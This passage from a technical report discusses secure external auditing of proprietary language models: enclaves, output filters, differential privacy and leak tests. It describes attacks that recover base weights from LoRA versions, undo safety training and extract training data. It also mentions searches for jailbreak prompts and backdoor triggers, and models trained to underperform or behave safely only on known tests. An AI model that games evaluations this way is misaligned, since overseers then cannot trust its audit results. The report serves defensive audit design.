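Ordinary further training can also make memorised material harder to reach without removing it. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) studied this in six small open models that had learned pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. The researchers trained the models on unrelated text until they recalled fewer pairs, then fine-tuned them on answers the models had generated. Recall of 100 test addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points.

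The largest gain was on GPT-2 Medium, from 42% to 63%. To check that the fine-tuning hadn't just taught the model to guess addresses from names, Li and colleagues applied the same adapters to a copy that had never seen the test addresses. It got 13% right with and without them. Recall on the original model still rose to 57% when the fine-tuning data contained none of the test names or addresses, so screening uploads for personal data wouldn't prevent this.

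The researchers explain the effect with the dot product described above, noting that training on one text lowers the loss on another if their gradients point in similar directions. This works for email addresses because many follow a common pattern. The gain shrank sharply when the researchers paired names with random strings. It almost disappeared when they had trained the model to unlearn the addresses. Recall rose only from 71.0% to 71.3% in one test and stayed at 32% in another. Unlearning sensitive records before an audit may therefore help, but the largest model tested had only 4 billion weights, and the attack needed token probabilities as well as fine-tuning.

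### Recovering the original weights from adapted versions

An auditor who receives the full weights of several fine-tuned versions of a model may be able to recover the original model too. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* for versions made with LoRA, with each adapter already merged into the weights.

Suppose a model has the weights 5, 7 and 2, and each of three fine-tuning runs starts from these weights and changes one of them. The resulting versions are (6, 7, 2), (5, 4, 2) and (5, 7, 9). Each original weight appears in two of the three versions, so an auditor who has all three can recover (5, 7, 2) by majority vote. With only the first two versions, the auditor couldn't tell whether the first weight had been 6 or 5.

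A real adapter changes almost every entry in a matrix, so there are no untouched entries to vote on. But it changes them along only a few directions, and different adapters use different directions. Horwitz and colleagues first guess the original matrix by averaging all the versions. They estimate each version's adapter as the low-rank matrix closest to the difference between that version and the guess, subtract each estimated adapter from its version, and average the results to get a new guess. Repeating these steps separates the original matrix from the adapters.

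"Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models" describes an attack that recovered an image classifier's original weights from five fine-tuned versions. The attack also reversed the preference training of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. The Mistral calculation took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards, without training data or running the model. At the time, the researchers knew of no developer that had released several versions of a foundation model aligned with LoRA, so the attack was a warning about future releases.

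A developer who hands over one set of merged weights from a proprietary model has already given away most of what they wanted to protect. If the developer used LoRA for safety training and hands over several merged results, the recipient can also recover the version from before that training. Returning the adapter separately avoids this because the adapter doesn't contain the original matrix.

#### What weight and output differences reveal about fine-tuning data

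Later work compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning to learn about the fine-tuning data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to choose public documents that could have produced the change in weights. These documents are substitutes for the fine-tuning data, but training on them reproduces much of what the fine-tuning achieved. On a news classification task, a model trained on the chosen documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark.

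*Diff Mining* (2026) needs only the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. It compares these scores over many contexts and ranks the tokens by how much fine-tuning favoured them. An auditor who can get these scores from a developer's model before and after safety training could use this method to learn what the training emphasised.

An auditor who supplied the fine-tuning data learns nothing new from these methods, but the developer could use them to learn about a confidential test set. The fine-tuned model can also reproduce its fine-tuning data. Salerno and colleagues found that StarCoder2-15B completed 7.5% of the samples that appeared once in its fine-tuning data and 60.9% of those that appeared more than three times, although it could already complete 30% of the repeated samples before fine-tuning.

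Common training settings may not prevent this. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), which tests membership inference on fine-tuned models, found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made no significant difference. Adapter gradients can expose the same data, as Sami and colleagues showed in federated learning. If the auditor's data is confidential, the developer should delete the adapter and the fine-tuned model along with the data.

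### Comparing fine-tuning with returned gradients

| What the auditor receives | What it reveals about the weights | What it reveals about the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Replies of a fine-tuned model | Little more than ordinary replies do | Memorised passages, including ones the auditor has never seen |
| Replies and training losses | About one equation per loss | The same passages, plus evidence of membership for the auditor's own texts |
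| Replies and an adapter | After a short run, nearly as much as adapter gradients; after a long one, a blurred sum | The same passages |
| Merged weights | A complete working model; with several LoRA versions, the original as well | Whatever the model can recite, with no filter or query limit |
| Parameter gradients on the auditor's prompts, without fine-tuning | Activations and errors throughout the model, and equations for the weights | Evidence of membership for texts the auditor already has |

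Fine-tuning access that returns only the model's replies is much safer for the weights than access that returns parameter gradients. It is probably worse for the training text, because researchers have used it to extract long passages from commercial models, and there is no comparable record of extraction using gradients on an auditor's own prompts. The usual ranking, which classes fine-tuning as grey-box access and gradients as white-box access, fits the risk to the weights but not the risk to the training data.

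A developer that keeps the fine-tuned model on its own servers can still filter the replies. In the book study, Google's filter blocked some of Gemini's replies and lowered its scores. But the blocked replies included the book's title and the position of the match, which showed the researchers that Google had a copy to compare against. A filter for an audit should return a refusal without these details.

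## Choosing where the computation runs and what leaves it

An auditor who uses gradients to find a harmful prompt needs to keep only the prompt. If the search runs where the model is hosted and returns only the prompt, the auditor never receives the gradients that an attack on the weights would need. An access agreement therefore has to specify which machines compute the gradients and what may leave those machines.

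### Four places to compute a gradient

| Place | Who could copy the weights | Who could read the auditor's prompts | How the auditor knows which model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's machines | The auditor, and anyone who breaks in | Nobody else | They hold the weights, but must trust that the developer sent the right ones |
| An interface run by the developer | Nobody outside the developer | The developer | The developer's word |
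| A room at the developer's offices | Nobody outside, unless a visitor smuggles them out | The developer | The developer's word |
| A secure enclave | Nobody outside, if the hardware holds | Nobody else, if the hardware holds | A signed record of the software, which can include a fingerprint of the weights |

Handing over the weights is the riskiest option for the developer. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

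An interface run by the developer is the cheapest option, but the auditor has to trust the developer about which model it serves. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a developer could swap in a better-behaved version of the model for the evaluation.

A room on site suits exploratory audits, because the auditor can look at one result before deciding what to compute next. Brundage and colleagues define two arrangements that would help. A clean room is an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information, and a clean team is a group of people who see confidential information but have no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. Either side could require a clean team. The developer could require that auditors who see gradients don't advise a rival, and the auditor could require that staff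 who see the test prompts don't train models.

### Three audits that can finish inside

#### Searching for harmful prompts

The search for 100 forbidden answers in the earlier example took 50,000 gradients. With a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, each token gradient has 2 million entries, or 4 MB in 16-bit numbers. Returning all of them would send the auditor 200 GB of data about the model.

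If the whole search runs inside, only the 100 prompts have to leave. A token from that vocabulary carries at most 17 bits, so the prompts come to about 4 KB, and replies of 500 tokens each would add about 100 KB. Query limits also stop getting in the way of honest searches, because the developer can let the program compute as many gradients as it needs and limit only what it releases.

The auditor can check the result afterwards by sending the prompts to the ordinary model, although its filters may block some of them.

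#### Attributing a decision to the input

For the auditor investigating a loan refusal, the program inside can take the dot product of each token's embedding gradient and its embedding. This reduces about 4.1 million numbers for a 1,000-token application to 1,000 scores. Adding up the scores within each field of the form reduces them to perhaps 20.

Even 20 scores can reveal the weights if the model is simple, and some credit models are linear. With the weights 2, −1 and 4 from earlier and an applicant whose three entries are 3, 2 and 1, the scores are 6, −2 and 4. The auditor knows the entries, so they can divide each score by its entry to recover the weight. Returning only the order of the fields prevents this, though an auditor could still narrow down the ratios between the weights by collecting the orders for many chosen applicants.

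A large score doesn't prove that the postcode decided a case, so the program should then change the postcode on a few hundred applications, rerun the model and report how many decisions changed.

#### Testing for a backdoor

Suppose the auditor suspects that a hidden phrase makes the model write insecure code. The program searches for a short string that has this effect on 100 coding tasks, then tests it on 100 new ones. It might report the string and the number of new tasks on which the model wrote insecure code: 94 with the string and one without it. The auditor can reproduce the finding from this information.

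Finding the string doesn't show that anyone planted it, because it may be an ordinary jailbreak. To tell whether it was planted, the auditor may need to examine activations or training data.

An empty result is harder to use because the auditor can't tell from outside whether the search was thorough or even whether it ran. An enclave can prove that it ran. To test whether the search could have found a backdoor, the auditor can run the same program on a copy of the model in which they have planted one.

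#### Exploring without a fixed plan

These audits work because the auditor can write the program in advance. Enclaves are less suited to exploration. *INTCC* (2026) explains that an enclave proves only what was in its memory at the start, while a person working interactively keeps changing what happens next. It proposes treating that person as untrusted and having the enclave check their actions as they work.

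A simpler option is for an auditor to develop a search on an open model first, then submit the code to run on the proprietary one. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) describes SafeInsights, a system that education researchers already use in this way. They develop their analysis on synthetic student records and submit the code. The organisation holding the real records reviews the code, runs it, and checks the aggregated results before releasing them. For the auditor, each bug that appears only on the proprietary model would require another round of review.

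### How an enclave keeps both sides' secrets

Auditors need confidentiality too. Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. Gradient audits fit this definition because the auditor needs results computed from the developer's secret weights, and the developer needs to know that the auditor's secret program isn't copying those weights into its results.

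Auditors have several reasons to hide their tests from the developer. Prompts it sees may end up in training data, and some contain sensitive material about weapons or cyberattacks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knew the tasks could train the model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

An enclave addresses both sides' concerns in the following steps, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain:

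1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check its signatures.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. Even the operating system's core can't read that memory, and debugging tools don't work inside, according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*.
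3. The chip computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the fingerprints. This signed record is called an attestation.
4. The auditor and the developer each compare the fingerprints with those of the software they agreed on. Only then do they send in the prompts and the weights.

Step 4 works only if both sides know what the software does, but each may want to hide some of its code. PySyft, which the nonprofit OpenMined built for this purpose, lets each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

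An enclave runs only the program that the two sides agreed on, but it doesn't limit what that program reveals. If the program returns raw parameter gradients, the auditor can solve for the weights just as they could without an enclave.

#### The Gemini pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method on a proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In the test mentioned earlier, AVERI gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the AILuminate benchmark. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests needed only the model's answers, so the pilot provides no evidence about gradients.

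Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code was proprietary and outsiders couldn't inspect it, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. They also acknowledge that outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and that Google's own service verified the attestation. An enclave is supposed to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust Google a good deal.

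An earlier trial, in 2024, showed that Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute could each approve or refuse every computation. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the model was GPT-2, which is public. The trial therefore proved less than some descriptions suggest, such as the statement in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) that the trial kept Anthropic's model weights private from the Institute.

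Enclaves could also help people who weren't part of the audit. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that publishes signed results in a public registry, so users can check whether the model they are using is the one that passed. That would make it harder to swap versions after an audit.

#### Weak points in the hardware

Makers of current enclaves accept weaker protection against physical attacks in return for speed, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The auditor's prompts are therefore more exposed in the developer's data centre, and the weights are more exposed in the auditor's. A third company's data centre is a reasonable compromise.

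*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's GPU enclaves, finds that they depend on a complex proprietary system that is hard to inspect. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing can't secure a whole system on its own.

### What enclaves cost in speed

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the largest test of white-box methods in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. It used vllm-lens, which copies out activations and can change them while the model runs, but it appears not to have computed any gradients.

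McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slows models by 33% to 38%. Their table shows 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the higher figure, 38.3%, seems to belong to another model that they don't name. Without the tool, GLM-5.1 slowed by only 6.7%.

The difference arises because an enclave hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic but slows its communication with the CPU. Normally the software records the sequence of GPU operations for one token and replays it with a single command. The tool can't inspect the operations within a replay, so it turns recording off, and hundreds of commands then cross the encrypted link for every token.

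These percentages compare the tool inside an enclave with the tool outside one, so they leave out the time the tool itself adds. The unnamed model took 0.445 seconds to run without the tool or an enclave and 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long.

The closest measurements for gradients come from training, which runs the same forward and backward passes. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found that enclaves reduced training speed by 18% to 21% when all the weights were updated, and by 30% to 32% with LoRA adapters. LoRA training slowed more because each step involves less arithmetic but nearly as many commands. The study comes from Tinfoil, which sells enclave services, and each figure rests on a single pair of runs, but a speed reduction of a fifth to a third is plausible for an audit that computes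 gradients.

Verma and Drean also note that on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H200, confidential mode leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell chips encrypt them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that software and configuration changes remove most of the slowdown for ordinary use of a model, though audit tools would need similar work.

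Speed is therefore a weak reason to refuse an enclave. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review.

### Filtering what leaves

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes combining an enclave, a standard interface that gives evaluators signals from inside the model without exposing its raw parameters, and a filter that limits how much they could extract from what leaves the enclave. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for production. The interface is still a design that has to be built and validated.

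A whitepaper from Pour Demain describes what looks like the same system. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the system's interface would let an auditor capture activations, change them, analyse which experts the model used, and obtain input gradients. The filter should probably be strictest about capturing and changing activations, because these come close to the access that Shi and Fu needed to recover weights.

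The simplest filter is a limit on output size. If each audit may release 10 MB, copying a 2-terabyte model exactly would take 200,000 audits. But a size limit does little to protect small secrets. A layer's width fits in two bytes, a memorised paragraph fits in a few hundred, and a single bit can reveal whether a document was in the training data.

Protecting small secrets requires limiting the kind of answer that can leave. For a prompt search, the filter could accept only a list of prompts, the model's replies and a success rate. A dishonest auditor could still write a program that hides about 42 bytes of secret information in each 20-token prompt, so the developer needs to review the program or supply a fixed set of functions that the auditor can combine.

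Some questions don't have numerical answers, such as whether the documents behind a dangerous drug dose discuss the drug. *Auditor in a box* suggests putting an open language model in the enclave to carry out commands that both sides have approved. The model could read the documents and answer yes or no. Both sides would first have to test how often it is wrong and whether the documents could mislead it.

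### Noise, rounding and other defences

| Defence | What it protects | What it costs the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise with a differential-privacy guarantee | Individual training records | Blurs the results, especially for small groups |
| Rounding | Weights, weakly | Little for rankings; hides small differences |
| Sparsifying (returning only the largest entries) | Weights, partly | Little for prompt searches; misses many small effects that add up |
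| Query limits | Weights and memorised text | Little if the search runs inside and the limit covers only releases; a great deal otherwise |
| Logging | Weights and data, by exposing misuse afterwards | Shows the developer the auditor's prompts, unless the logs stay in the enclave |
| Contracts | All the secrets, by deterrence | May restrict what the auditor can publish |

Sparsifying a low-rank gradient protects less than it seems to. The toy gradient from earlier had the rows (2, 1, 3) and (−4, −2, −6). If the developer returns only the three largest entries by magnitude, the auditor sees (?, ?, 3) and (−4, ?, −6). The rows are multiples of each other, so the missing top-left entry must be 3 × (−4) / (−6) = 2. Only the middle column stays hidden. At full size, returning 1% of a 4,096 by 4,096 gradient gives the auditor about 168,000 numbers, and 8,191 can be enough to determine a one-token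 gradient.

#### What differential privacy guarantees

For every record and every set S of possible answers, differential privacy requires that

P(answer in S, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S, without it) + δ

and the same with the two cases exchanged. A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Let S be the answers that an auditor would treat as evidence that the record was used. The formula then limits the true-positive rate of any membership test. With ε = 1, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most about 2.7% of members. With ε = 10 the formula rules out nothing at that rate, although the attack by Wahdany and colleagues found only 1.7% of members in practice.

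To release the total gradient for a group of documents under this guarantee, the developer computes each document's gradient separately and shrinks any that exceed a maximum length, which is called clipping. With a maximum of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing a document then changes the total by at most 1. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each entry of the total is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000.

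The noise affects the audit more when the group of documents is small. Suppose the auditor wants to know how strongly the documents push the model in one particular direction. Noise of about 5 hardly matters for 1,000 documents, which can contribute up to 1,000, but it could easily hide the answer for ten documents, which can contribute at most 10. Each further answer also weakens the guarantee, and ten answers at ε = 1 can add up to ε = 10, so the developer has to set a limit on the total ε.

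#### Why this noise doesn't protect the weights

Noise calibrated to hide one record can leave the weights exposed, because the weights affect every record's gradient. For example, a developer might have a model with a single weight of 3 and no bias, and 1,000 private records, each with an input of 1 and a target between −1 and 1. The loss is half the squared error, so each record's gradient is 3 minus its target. No gradient is longer than 4, so the developer sets the clipping length at 4 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 20.

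If the auditor knows that the targets average zero, they expect the total to be 1,000 times the weight. They receive 3,000, give or take 20, and divide by 1,000 to estimate the weight as 3.00, give or take 0.02. The noise hides whether any particular record was included, but the auditor learns the weight to within about 1%.

Differential privacy protects individual training records, not the weights. A developer who trained an entire model with it could publish all the weights without breaking the guarantee for any training record. Giving the weights a similar guarantee would take so much noise that the answers would be nearly the same for very different models, and the audit would reveal almost nothing.

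The guarantee also doesn't apply in the usual way to gradients on the auditor's own prompts. No training record enters that computation directly, so the developer has no per-record gradients to clip. A formal guarantee for the training data would have to come from how the developer trained the model.

### Rating the risk before and after safeguards

Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed rating of the risks of outside access. They consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Their matrix rates each type of access as low, medium or high risk for threats such as model theft and accidental exposure. They describe the ratings as indicative.

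Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high for read access to a model's internals. They rate it as medium even for ordinary querying, because a competitor could train a copy on the answers. Write access, which includes fine-tuning, is the riskiest type overall. They don't rate gradients separately, and mention them only together with the weights, as part of white-box access. In rating the theft risk as high, they assume that someone could copy the weights directly, so a developer shouldn't cite that rating against an auditor whose gradients never leave an enclave.

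Charnock and colleagues are less worried, because they consider leaks by evaluators unlikely. They think technical safeguards, together with practices from other industries such as dividing sensitive duties, can probably manage the risk. Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" arrangement, which withholds only a copy of the weights, rests on a similar judgement.

These views conflict less than they appear to, because the matrix rates access before any safeguards are applied. Hurel and colleagues list safeguards separately, including enclaves, environments that block exports, credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require auditors to destroy data. They recommend differential privacy only for data. But neither side measures how much any safeguard reduces leakage, so their disagreement about the remaining risk is a matter of judgement.

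Some of these safeguards could also harm the audit, because session logs and reviews of query patterns would show the developer what the auditor is testing. Bucknall and colleagues complain that proposals for secure access rarely consider the evaluator's privacy. The developer could run the reviews inside the enclave, or give them to a clean team that has no role in training the model.

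## Testing an access arrangement for leaks before the audit starts

A developer can measure part of what a gradient interface leaks before the audit starts. It can set up the planned interface on a public model, attack it, and measure how much more the attack recovers with gradients than without them.

### The test in five steps

1. Name the secret and the attacker. "The weights" is too vague, because an exact copy, a working imitation and the embedding table alone each call for a different attack. The description of the attacker should cover what they already know, how many queries they get and who might help them.
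2. Fix the baseline, which is everything the auditor would receive if the developer refused gradients. For many audits that means replies and token probabilities.
3. Choose an open-weight model as a stand-in and put the planned interface in front of it, with the same rounding, noise and query limits. The attack program sees only the interface, and the tester checks its results against the public weights.
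4. Run the best known attack on the baseline alone, then run it again with gradients added.
5. Report the difference, its margin of error, the query budget and any channels the test left out. Compare the difference with a limit that both sides agreed before the test.

Oksuz and colleagues call this difference marginal leakage. They define it for explanations of a model's decisions, which include input gradients, but it works for any extra signal:

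Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here A is the attacker, o is the model's ordinary output, e is the extra signal, K is the attacker's other knowledge and Q is the number of queries. M is a score that rises as the attack improves. It could be the share of inputs on which a copy agrees with the original for an attack on weights, or the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate for an attack on training data.

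Suppose a copy agrees with the stand-in on 62% of inputs when the attacker sees only outputs, and on 71% when they also see gradients. Δ is 9 percentage points, provided that K and Q were the same in both runs. If the second run also had twice as many queries, some of the gain might come from the extra queries. The developer could then refuse gradients when a lower query limit would have solved the problem.

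Published attacks often change several things at once. Oksuz and colleagues describe a membership attack on image classifiers that used explanations to choose which parts of a picture to disturb. It identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. But a version that chose the parts without explanations also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. They also describe an extraction attack that allows a cleaner comparison because its design was the same with and without explanations. Adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

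Holding the attacker fixed means taking the baseline score from the best method that doesn't need gradients, because an attacker without them would switch to that method. If the baseline instead came from the same program with its gradient input blanked out, the test would attribute to gradients information that the outputs already reveal.

### Planting records to measure training-data leakage

When the secret is the weights, the tester can compare the attacker's answer with the actual weights. Leaks of training data are harder to test for, because a model may predict a text well without having been trained on it. To deal with this, the tester writes a set of texts, usually called canaries, and flips a coin to decide whether each one goes into the training data. Only chance separates the included texts from the excluded ones, so a difference in how the model responds to them is evidence of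 leakage.

Older audits of this kind involved training well over 100 models to test a single canary (Dagréou, Dorseuil et al., 2026, *Detectability without Interference*). Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023, *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*) showed how to audit with one model by planting many canaries at once. The tester trains the model and scores every canary with the attack. They then guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and make no guess about the rest.

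The number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε, the privacy loss from the previous section. If training satisfies differential privacy with a given ε (and a negligible δ), each guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This is 50% when ε is 0 and 75% when ε is about 1.1. The tester's lower bound, with 95% confidence, is the smallest ε that would make the observed number of correct guesses at least 5% likely.

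| Guesses | Correct | ε implied by the raw percentage | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 90 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | Unlimited | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Unlimited | 5.8 |

The number of guesses therefore limits how much leakage the test can demonstrate. With 100 guesses, even a perfect score shows only that ε is at least 3.5, and 60 correct guesses show almost nothing. If the developer promised a particular ε and the lower bound is higher, the promise is almost certainly false. Without such a promise, ε can still be used to compare leaks.

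To measure what gradients add, the tester guesses about the same canaries twice, once from outputs alone and once with gradients. Suppose 600 of 1,000 guesses are right the first time and 700 of 1,000 the second. The lower bounds are 0.30 and 0.73, but subtracting them doesn't give a lower bound on the difference, because the true value for outputs alone could be well above 0.30. It is safer to report the 100 extra correct guesses, with a margin of error from resampling the canaries.

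#### Canaries for language models

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on company emails with 3,000 canaries among them, and kept another 3,000 canaries out. They scored each canary by how much fine-tuning raised its log-probability:

score = log P(canary) after fine-tuning − log P(canary) before

Subtracting the earlier value calibrates the score for each text.

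The choice of canary made a large difference. The best canaries for membership tests were emails that an instruction-tuned version of the same model wrote at a high temperature, which makes it pick unlikely words more often. These emails were strange enough to stand out but enough like language for the model to learn. Strings of random tokens were stranger but did worse unless they appeared 30 times.

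In the main tests, each canary appeared ten times, and the canaries together made up 6.4% of the training data. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using fewer in a production model. Dagréou and colleagues point out that more canaries don't always make a better test, because they can interfere with one another and lower each other's scores.

A text that appears only once in the pretraining data is hard to detect. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained open models on up to 500 billion tokens and inserted passages, biographies and test questions into the training data between 0 and 256 times. The table shows how well the loss alone identified inserted biographies in the 8-billion-weight model trained on the largest corpus.

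| Copies planted | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 |

All the planted text made up only 0.016% of that corpus. Wei and colleagues tried four membership tests, none of which used gradients. Because the models and planted texts are public, anyone could run a gradient test on them. That would be a fairer test than the benchmarks that separate members from non-members by date.

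#### Testing a model that is already finished

A tester who arrives after training can't plant anything in the training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) instead uses texts known to be in the training data and texts known not to be. As with WikiMIA, the two groups may differ in date or topic, so the raw result needs correcting.

Cebere and colleagues' correction starts by estimating how likely each text is to be a member from the text alone. Suppose that, for every text the tester labels a member, style and topic alone put the odds of membership at 4 to 1. A model with ε = 1 can raise those odds to about 11 to 1, so up to 92% of the guesses could be right. A tester who ignored style and topic would take 92% accuracy to mean an ε of 2.4. The method gave usable bounds for an image classifier and a small GPT-2 model, but it needs members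 and non-members that overlap in style and topic.

### Counting what 10,000 queries release

Before running any attack, the tester can count the numbers the interface would return. For example, an auditor might send 10,000 queries of 200 tokens each to a model with 70 billion weights and a width of 8,192. An input gradient at the embeddings has 8,192 numbers per token, so the total is 10,000 × 200 × 8,192, or about 16.4 billion.

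| What the auditor receives | Numbers | Share of the parameter count | Size in 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss value for each query | 10,000 | 0.00001% | 20 KB |
| Input gradients for all the queries | 16.4 billion | 23% | 33 GB |
| One full parameter gradient | 70 billion | 100% | 140 GB |

Under the earlier assumptions of equal precision and incompressible weights, an attacker can recover at most one weight for each value they receive. The input gradients therefore can't yield an exact copy of the whole model, and the loss values can't determine more than 10,000 weights.

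These are upper limits, and an attack may recover far less. No published method recovers a large language model's weights from input gradients, so the 23% is not the share of the weights that the auditor learns. The count for the parameter gradient is also too high. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the gradient has 67 million entries, but its low rank means that at most about 3.2 million of those numbers are independent.

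A small byte count can also be misleading, because the 20 KB of loss values is useless for copying the model but enough to run a simple membership test on 10,000 documents.

The developer should also count how many numbers the baseline already releases. If the auditor receives a probability for each of 100,000 possible tokens at every position, that is 200 billion numbers, about 12 times as many as the input gradients. Most of them are redundant, because the model computes each list from 8,192 activations. A count can rule out an exact copy when the total is well below the size of the secret. Above that level, the developer can find out how much the numbers reveal only by running an attack.

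### When a low result is misleading

#### The attack was too weak

A low score may reflect a poor attack. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an image model whose training guaranteed an ε of at most 8. Their tester sees the noisy gradient at every training step and measures how far it points in each canary's direction. Two earlier methods of analysing these measurements gave lower bounds on ε of about 3.3 and 4.7. Agrawal and colleagues got about 6.7 by using the full distribution of measurements, whereas the earlier methods reduced each one to a yes-or-no guess.

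The canaries can also be too weak. At the same guaranteed limit of 8, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports bounds of 0.12 to 0.15 with random canaries and 0.39 with optimised ones. Results also depend on what the tester can see. For training with a limit of 4, *UniAud* (2025) reports about 1.3 for the best earlier black-box result and about 2.2 for white-box audits.

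The tester can expose a weak attack by creating a leak on purpose and checking whether the attack finds it. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys* (2026) did this with leaks of increasing size. A score based on guessing tokens began to respond at a leak size of about 0.04 to 0.06, but a membership score stayed flat throughout, so a reassuring membership score would not have been evidence of safety. Even a strong attack can't prove safety, and Mitchell and colleagues describe a low result as necessary but often insufficient.

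#### The stand-in was unlike the real model

Apertus 70B looks like an ideal stand-in for the model in the counting example. It has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and its weights, code and training recipe are public. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they also planted passages from old books in its training data, repeating them up to 128 times.

It would be a good choice for testing weight recovery but a bad one for testing memorisation, because its developers trained it with a Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn passages word for word. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with and without this method. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-weight model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for overlap with most of the planted texts, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4.

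Memorisation also depends on model size and training history. Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorised text after fewer copies and that a larger corpus weakened memorisation. Text planted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end. A small stand-in model trained on a small corpus could therefore overstate or understate the leak.

The developer can check how well the stand-in matches the real model by running the output-only attack on both. If the scores differ widely, the gradient result from the stand-in probably won't carry over to the real model. Similar scores are encouraging but don't prove that the gradients behave alike.

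#### Several auditors pooled their answers

In the counting example, one auditor receives 16.4 billion numbers, far fewer than the model's 70 billion weights. Five auditors with the same allowance together receive 82 billion, so the argument that ruled out an exact copy no longer holds. The five auditors need not be separate organisations. Oksuz and colleagues note that an attacker can spread queries across several identities.

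If an attack's score is still climbing when it reaches the query limit, that is a warning sign, and the tester should rerun the attack with the combined allowance of everyone who will have access. During the audit, the developer can look for accounts whose queries complement each other, for example by covering different parts of one systematic list.

#### Repeated audits added up

Noise that hides a training record in one audit may fail to hide it when the audit is repeated. Suppose an attacker can use the noisy answers from one audit to identify 9% of the training records at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the noise is normally distributed and independent each time, the attacker can identify about 37% at the same false-positive rate by combining the answers from four such audits of the same model.

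The tester can detect this problem by sending the same query twice. If the answers differ, the interface is adding fresh noise, and an attacker can average it away. The developer should then test the whole planned series of audits and carry the privacy budget over from one audit to the next.

#### Another channel filled in the gaps

A channel can pass a leak test on its own and still leak in combination with another. *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training* studied an arrangement that divides a language model between two parties and uses decoys to hide private data. The data sent forward through the model passed the leak test, but the returned gradients exposed the decoys in all 4,096 frames tested. All six defended versions failed when the attacker could see both channels, although clipping the gradients and adding noise suppressed the attacks that the paper scored.

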